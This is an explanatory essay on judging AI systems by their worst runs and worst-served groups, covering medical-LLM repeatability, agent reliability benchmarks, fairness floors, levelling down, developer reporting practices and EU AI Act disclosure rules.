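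Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, applied the measure to six models. To test repeatability, they chose 60 of 2,069 clinical questions developed by specialist physicians and had each model answer each one ten times. By $k=10$, Gemini-2.5 and Qwen3-235B had lost about two thirds of their score. DeepSeek-R1 fell from between 0.6 and 0.8 at small values of $k$ to about 0.4, and Claude 3.7 ended below 0.1. MedGPT, a specialised medical model, kept the highest score but still lost about a third.

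There are reasons to be careful with this ranking. Medlinker, the company that makes MedGPT, employs Wang and several of the other researchers. DeepSeek-R1 graded all the answers, including its own. An unfairly low grade also affects worst-at-k more than it affects an average, because one such grade among ten can determine the score for the question. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

Some decline is also inevitable for any system whose answers vary. If the scores for a question follow a normal distribution, the lowest of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, or about 15 points if the standard deviation is 10. Doctors' answers vary too, and a worst-at-10 score for doctors would help a hospital judge how serious these drops are. A patient who asks once should expect the average score, but worst-at-10 estimates how bad the worst of ten patients' answers will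 be, so it is most relevant when many patients ask the same question.

### Whether agents have become more reliable

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks: GAIA, whose 165 tasks require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and the airline part of τ-bench. They dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also gave each agent five paraphrases of every task, and made tools fail or changed the format of the tools' output.

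Their overall score is the plain average of three parts:

- Consistency combines how far repeated runs agree in their outcome, in the actions taken, and in cost and time.
- Predictability measures how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success.
- Robustness compares accuracy under altered conditions with accuracy under normal ones.

They report safety separately, because averaging it with the rest could hide rare but serious harm.

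Accuracy rose rapidly over the two years, but the overall reliability score improved only slightly, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents often failed on tasks that they had solved in another run, even with temperature set to zero where possible. They mostly chose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. However, their stated confidence came to match their success rates better, and the newest models broke fewer rules.

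The size of the lag depends partly on how the researchers measure reliability. For a task with success rate $p$, the outcome part of consistency is $(2p-1)^2$. If an agent's success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency falls from 0.64 to 0. If the success rate then rises to 90%, consistency only returns to 0.64, although the agent is far more useful than at the start. Pass^5 would have risen from almost zero to 3% and then 59%. The consistency formula may also help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, since a weak model can fail very consistently. Another reason, Rabanser and colleagues suggest, is that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more between runs.

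Prompt robustness has a different weakness as a worst-case measure. It is

$$R_{\text{prompt}}=\min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy on paraphrases}}{\text{accuracy on original wordings}},\,1\right)$$

The score compares two averages, so an agent can start failing some tasks when they are paraphrased, start passing as many others, and still get a perfect 1. Even so, scores differed substantially between models, and the newest models improved only modestly. Most models already scored close to the maximum when tools failed or data formats changed, so the overall score could not rise much.

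Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that models will become reliable once they are capable enough. An agent that always succeeds is consistent by definition, but they argue that current agents are far from always succeeding and that developers keep giving them harder tasks. They also accept that consistency isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well but be of little use.

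The newest models in the study are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Stronger models have appeared since, so these results can't show whether reliability still lags behind accuracy. The τ-bench results also rest on only 26 tasks, and each benchmark used only one agent design.

### Worst runs within a group

An evaluator can compute any of these scores separately for each group. Suppose a company's support agent solves 90% of requests in both English and Amharic. In English it always fails on the same tenth of requests, while in Amharic each attempt has an independent 10% chance of failing. The per-attribute averages are equal, but pass^8 is 90% in English and 43% in Amharic.

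*SEATauBench* (2026) applies repeated runs to agents that serve customers in Southeast Asian languages. It reports the success rate on one attempt and the ratio of pass^3 to that rate, which is 1 if the agent always solves the same tasks. The ratio should be read with the success rate, because an agent with a success rate of 80% and a pass^3 of 60% in one language has the same ratio, 0.75, as it would with 40% and 30% in another, although it succeeds twice as often in the first. τ-trait, which *CAST* (2026) describes, extends τ-bench with simulated customers who have different personas and also uses pass^k. Two of its four domains have 20 tasks or fewer, so scores for those individual domains will be very imprecise.

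To report worst-at-k by language, an evaluator could ask the system the same 60 questions in each language, collect ten answers to each, and use the same $k$ for every score. Ten languages would require 6,000 answers, but 60 questions per language still wouldn't give much precision. If an agent attempts 60 tasks eight times each and its pass^8 is 43%, the margin of error is about ±12 points. More runs of the same tasks would narrow the margin somewhat but wouldn't substitute for a wider range of tasks. The lowest of the ten language scores will also tend to be too low, as happens whenever the minimum is taken from a set of noisy scores.

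If the evaluator also varies the wording, native speakers should write or check the wordings in each language. The evaluator should run each wording several times and average the results before picking the worst one. Otherwise, random variation between runs in a language will look like sensitivity to wording.

The grader can also create a false gap between languages. Suppose a model judge wrongly gives a very low score to 1% of good answers in English and 5% in Amharic. This lowers the average score for Amharic by at most 4 points more than for English. But with ten good answers per question, about 10% of the English questions and 40% of the Amharic ones have at least one answer with a wrongly low score. As with faulty spelling variants, someone who reads Amharic can check for this by reading only the lowest-scoring answers.

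## Deciding by the average, the worst score or the gap

After an evaluator scores a system by dialect, language or wording, someone still has to decide whether to release it. Suppose the company must choose among three new versions of its comment filter, and the minority dialect again makes up 4% of comments.

| | Filter A | Filter B | Filter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dialect | 97% | 93% | 81% |
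| Minority dialect | 70% | 86% | 80% |
| Average | 95.9% | 92.7% | 81.0% |
| Lowest group score | 70% | 86% | 80% |
| Gap between groups | 27 points | 7 points | 1 point |

A buyer who goes by the average chooses A, one who goes by the lowest score chooses B, and one who wants the smallest gap chooses C. Filter C is hard to defend, because B is better for both groups, but buyers can reasonably disagree about A and B. On 10,000 comments, A makes 408 mistakes and B makes 728. Switching from A to B means 64 fewer mistakes on minority-dialect comments and 384 more on standard ones, so B is the better choice only if a mistake on a minority-dialect comment counts more than six times as much as one on a standard comment.

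### The case for the lowest score

The case for B starts with the fact that A's higher accuracy for some writers doesn't help the others. Someone who writes in the minority dialect gets 70% accuracy from A, while other writers get 97%. A group score is also an average, and some dialect writers may get 90% while others get 50%. That is a reason to look at smaller groups or individual writers rather than return to the overall average.

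A better objection is that some people do experience the average. If the forum pays moderators to correct every mistake, 408 corrections cost less than 728. The premise therefore applies to judging how well the filter serves its users, but the forum can still use the average to plan its budget.

The second premise is that the errors harm the people in the group. Lin and colleagues list examples from speech technology. Commercial speech recognition transcribes second-language speakers less accurately in automatically scored job interviews. Voice assistants often fail for people who stutter. Medical dictation software makes more errors with accented speech, which can include wrong drug names and doses.

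However, how much harm an error does depends on how the system is used. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) compares two uses of facial recognition. When police search a crowd for wanted people, a false match can lead to an unjustified arrest. When a government checks that foreigners are complying with their visas, a missed match can make someone look like an offender. An evaluator therefore has to choose a measure that reflects the harm before looking for the group with the worst score. The harm may also fall on someone outside that group. A comment filter that deletes a harmless comment in dialect harms the writer, but if it misses an abusive one, it harms the person the comment attacks.

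The third premise is that the average doesn't show when a model does badly for one group. For example, removing two layers from a speech recogniser improved its average performance but raised the error rate for Black speakers. But publishing every group's score would solve this without making the lowest one decisive, so the third premise seems to be a reason only to measure and report group scores. The case for deciding by the lowest score rests on the first two premises.

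### When one group's text is harder

A low score is a fair criticism of a system only if a better system could have scored higher. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible predictor will generally perform differently across groups, because the best achievable score depends on the cases in each group.

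Suppose a filter recognises 95% of harmless comments and 75% of abusive ones in both dialects. If 10% of standard-dialect comments are abusive, its accuracy in that dialect is 93%. If 30% of minority-dialect comments are abusive, its accuracy there is 89%. The 4-point gap comes entirely from the different mix of labels, known as label shift. An evaluator can detect this by comparing accuracy between the dialects separately for harmless and abusive comments.

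Groups can also differ in how often they produce difficult inputs. For example, sarcasm might be equally hard to classify in both dialects but more common in one. Pfohl and colleagues suggest reweighting the examples so that the groups have the same mix of inputs before comparing them. If the gap then disappears, the difference in mix explains it.

In a third pattern, the correct output for the same input differs between groups, as with reclaimed slurs. Giving the system information about the group should then improve its predictions. The scores alone don't show which pattern applies, so the evaluator has to make assumptions about how the data arose. If the test data don't represent the real population, both the plain comparison and the adjusted one may be wrong.

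This objection is stronger against the gap than against the lowest score. An evaluator can prefer B's 86% on the minority dialect to A's 70% without believing that equal scores are possible, and B's score shows that 86% is attainable. When there is only one candidate, the evaluator can compare each group's score with the best that any existing system or careful human reader achieves on the same text. If the company needs 92% accuracy on the minority dialect, a system that scores 89% isn't good enough, whatever the cause of the shortfall.

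### An attempt to improve the worst case in hospitals

Even if the company agrees that the lowest score matters most, its developers may not know how to raise it. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested ways to do this using patient records from three US databases, the largest covering 212,140 people. They trained models to predict deaths in hospital, long stays and readmissions, and scored them by age, sex, and race and ethnicity.

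The researchers used standard training on all patients as the baseline and compared it with separate models for each group, training on equal numbers from each group, choosing the model with the best worst-group result, and five versions of distributionally robust optimization, the method that Sagawa and colleagues used. None consistently improved results overall, for the worst group or for individual groups, but there were a few exceptions. For example, training on equal numbers from each group made the predicted risk of death more accurate for Black patients.

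Balancing helped much more on CivilComments, probably because it corrected the classifiers' bias towards the more common label. If a model already uses the available information well, reweighting the same records adds nothing. Pfohl and colleagues recommend collecting more data on the weak groups, or more informative data about each patient. They acknowledge that the methods might help more elsewhere, because their datasets were large and they grouped patients by only one attribute at a time. They also acknowledge that some groups were too small to show a modest improvement.

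The study also shows that which group is "worst" can depend on the measure. With few exceptions, groups with higher death rates had higher cross-entropy loss, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to the actual outcome. This would happen even with a model that gave every patient the death rate of their age group. Its loss would be about 0.17 for patients aged 75 to 90, of whom 4.1% died, and 0.04 for those aged 30 to 45, of whom 0.6% died.

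Another measure, AUC, is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. Among racial and ethnic groups, white patients had the lowest AUC, at 0.80, although the differences were small. Black patients had the least accurate predicted risks. A third group had the highest death rate and so would be expected to have the highest loss. A developer told to help "the worst group" could have worked on any of the three.

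One of the five versions tried to correct for this by subtracting the part of the loss that comes from the death rate. When the researchers grouped patients by age, distributionally robust optimization made predictions worse, particularly for younger patients, though this version worsened them the least. An evaluator should therefore choose the measure before seeing the results, and check that it doesn't mainly reflect how common the outcome is.

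### Closing a gap by making one group worse

Filter C illustrates what Mittelstadt and colleagues call levelling down. They describe an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its developers first move some borderline Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk". This catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. The developers stop when going further would cause too many false alarms, but a gap remains. They could close it by moving some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". The system would then miss cancers equally often in both groups, but no Black patient would be better off.

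Fairness software can narrow the gap by lowering the stronger group's score, even when no one intends it. Many fairness methods look for the most accurate model that satisfies a rule of equal performance. Changing predictions on borderline cases reduces accuracy least, because the model is often wrong on them anyway, so the software raises the weaker group's score a little and lowers the stronger group's a little. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on income and credit data. In both, the gap shrank partly because the better-off group's results got worse, which a report of the gap alone would not show.

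A system can get equal scores for every group by ignoring its input. Lin and colleagues give the example of a voice-verification system that accepts everybody. Its error rates are the same for every group, but it doesn't keep any impostors out.

Mittelstadt and colleagues still think the gap is useful as a warning, but they object to choosing systems by it. They accept levelling down in some cases, for instance when a college can't afford to fund women's sport at the level of men's and has to cut the men's budget. Accuracy rarely works that way, since missing a white patient's cancer doesn't help anybody else. It matters whether one group's loss is necessary for another's gain. If no available filter scores both 97% and 86%, the 4 points that standard-dialect writers lose in the switch from A to B are necessary for the minority dialect's 16-point gain. The further 12 points they would lose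 with C would not help the minority dialect.

### Setting a floor

A buyer who compares only the lowest scores avoids C but can still neglect everyone else. They would choose a fourth filter that scored 86.1% on both dialects over B, even though the score would fall by 6.9 points on 96% of the comments and rise by only 0.1 points on the other 4%. They would also choose a filter even if every candidate were too poor to use.

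The company can avoid both problems by setting a floor, a minimum score that a filter must reach for every group, and choosing the filter with the best average among those that meet it. With a floor of 65%, it would choose A, with 85% it would choose B, and with 90% it would reject all three. It would not choose C over B at any floor.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose floors of this kind under the name "minimum rate constraints". In a demonstration on income data, they first required equal rates of favourable decisions, and the better-off group's rate fell steadily. They then required a minimum rate for every group, and the worse-off group's rate rose until it matched the other, after which both rose together. They showed results for the training data because noise in new data would have made the pattern less clear, so the demonstration doesn't establish that a floor will hold in use. Their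 method also applies a different cut-off to each group, which a comment filter could do only if it knew each writer's dialect.

Someone has to choose the floor, and a floor of 85% would reject a filter that scores 84.9% but accept one that scores 85.1%, though the two hardly differ. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that a minimum threshold also doesn't settle which quantity it should apply to. A floor on accuracy could accept a filter that deletes far too many harmless comments about one religion. Separate floors for harmless and abusive comments seem better for the comment filter.

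The company also has to decide who bears the risk of an imprecise score. Suppose the floor is 85% and the filter gets 86% of 250 minority-dialect comments right. The margin of error is about 4 points, so its true accuracy could easily be below the floor. If the company requires the whole 95% interval to be above 85%, the filter needs to score about 89% on 250 comments, or 86.4% on 2,500. If the company rejects a filter only when the whole interval is below 85%, a filter that gets 29 of 40 comments right (72.5%) will pass, so developers benefit from testing small groups on few examples. The first rule gives developers a reason to collect more examples, but it will also reject some adequate filters, especially when there are many groups.

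### Whether a rare variant deserves a veto

Requiring a minimum score is more controversial when it applies to the worst variant of each sentence, because worst-case tests don't account for how often people use each variant. The argument for protecting small groups doesn't automatically extend to rare variants.

Someone who writes in a rare dialect may get poor service from a comment filter every day, while a rare typing error may affect many people once each. If a spelling occurs in one comment in 10,000 and the filter always gets it wrong, that adds one mistake per 10,000 comments, which a company could reasonably leave unfixed.

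A rare failure should be enough to reject a model when its consequences are severe or when somebody can cause it on purpose. If a hospital's doctors dictate 1,000 prescriptions a day, a phrase that occurs once in 10,000 prescriptions will come up about every ten days. If the software writes down ten times the dose when it hears that phrase, a high average score doesn't make it acceptable. For ordinary comments, it would probably be enough to require a minimum average score for each dialect, and a minimum worst-case score only for spellings that abusers are likely to try.

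### Testing a pass rule

In Tan and colleagues' framework, ethicists set the pass thresholds after consulting other experts and the people affected. Regulators would set minimum standards for an industry, and companies could set stricter ones for themselves. For worst-case tests, Tan and colleagues recommend stating the threshold as a limit on the difference between the average-case and worst-case scores. For spelling, for example, the limit might be 10 points.

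| | Average-case score | Worst-case score | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly poor filter | 55% | 52% | 3 points | Pass |
| Good but uneven filter | 96% | 84% | 12 points | Fail |

The rule passes a filter that is barely better than guessing and fails one whose worst-case score is far above the other's average. Dividing the difference by the average doesn't help, because it gives 5.5% for the weaker filter and 12.5% for the better one. The developer of the better filter could also get it to pass by letting its average-case score fall to 93% while its worst-case score stayed at 84%, which would reduce the difference to 9 points. This is levelling down again, this time between common and rare spellings rather than two groups of people.

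The difference between the average and worst-case scores also grows with the number of variants. For the earlier filter that fails on 5% of every sentence's variants, the difference is 18 points with five variants and 59 with twenty. A limit of 10 points therefore has no fixed meaning unless the rule also sets the number of variants.

The difference between the average and worst-case scores is still useful for finding which attributes cause trouble. If software that marks difficult exam answers scores 70% on average and 68% on the worst spellings, its main problem is the difficulty of the task, and correcting the spelling would help little. Checking only whether the worst-case score meets a minimum wouldn't show that. The simplest fix is to keep the difference for this purpose and also require a minimum worst-case score.

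### What developers publish

A buyer can apply a minimum score to each group only if someone has published the group scores or the buyer can measure them. Many developers release a model card, which describes a model's training data, intended uses, test results and known limitations. Tan and colleagues suggest adding the average-case and worst-case scores for every attribute tested to the card, and keeping the altered examples so that auditors can inspect them.

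In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected developers' release reports for 186 models, published between 2018 and the third quarter of 2025, and rated how fully each covered seven topics. One topic was performance disparity, meaning differences in how well a model works for different groups. On each topic, a report scored 0 for no information, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little detail about the method, and 3 for results that a reader could properly interpret.

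The quarterly figures imply that reports averaged about 0.7 for performance disparity, below the score for a vague mention, and that at most 66 of the 186 reports (35%) gave concrete results on it. Reporting on bias and environmental impact declined over time, while reporting on performance disparity stayed poor, averaging 0.6 in 2023 and 0.7 in both 2024 and the first three quarters of 2025. Developers differed widely, with BigScience averaging 2.3, Cohere 2.0, Google 1.3, OpenAI 1.2, Anthropic 0.7, and Ai2 and Z.ai zero.

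Across all seven topics, evaluations by outsiders scored 2.64 and those by developers 0.77. This comparison is biased toward outsiders, because the researchers found outside studies by searching for each topic, and a study of group differences naturally describes the differences it found. Still, a buyer is more likely to find useful group scores in outside research than in a developer's own report. The ratings measure only how much detail a report contains, not how good the test was.

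Ten interviews with model developers suggest why developers report so little. One interviewee said that their company ran such evaluations only if they helped to sell the product, affected business metrics or were legally required. Another said that companies worry about offensive output because it damages their reputation, and that performance differences between groups carry less of that risk. The interviewees were few and mostly from Europe and North America, but their explanation fits the higher scores for reporting on sensitive content.

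### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act will require some developers to report group performance. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include software for recruitment and for marking students' work, but probably not an ordinary comment filter. According to *Article 13* in the European Commission's online edition of the amended text, the instructions supplied with a high-risk system must state, "when appropriate, its performance regarding specific persons or groups of persons" on which it is meant to be used.

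The words "when appropriate" let developers leave group scores out of the instructions. The European Commission's *Annex 4* requires, without that qualification, that the technical documentation cover the system's accuracy for specific persons or groups as well as its expected overall accuracy. But this documentation is mainly for regulators, while the instructions go to the organisations that use the system. A school that buys marking software could therefore receive less information about group scores than the authorities can see.

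Neither duty applies yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments passed this year moved the start date for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the rules start on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The amendments also extend the legal basis for processing certain personal data to detect bias, which may help developers obtain the group labels they need.

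The two provisions require information about group performance but don't set a pass mark or specify which groups to test or how many examples to use. Technical standards could settle some of this. The European standards bodies missed their deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Unless a later standard prohibits it, a developer could report 70% accuracy for a group from 40 examples and give no margin of error.
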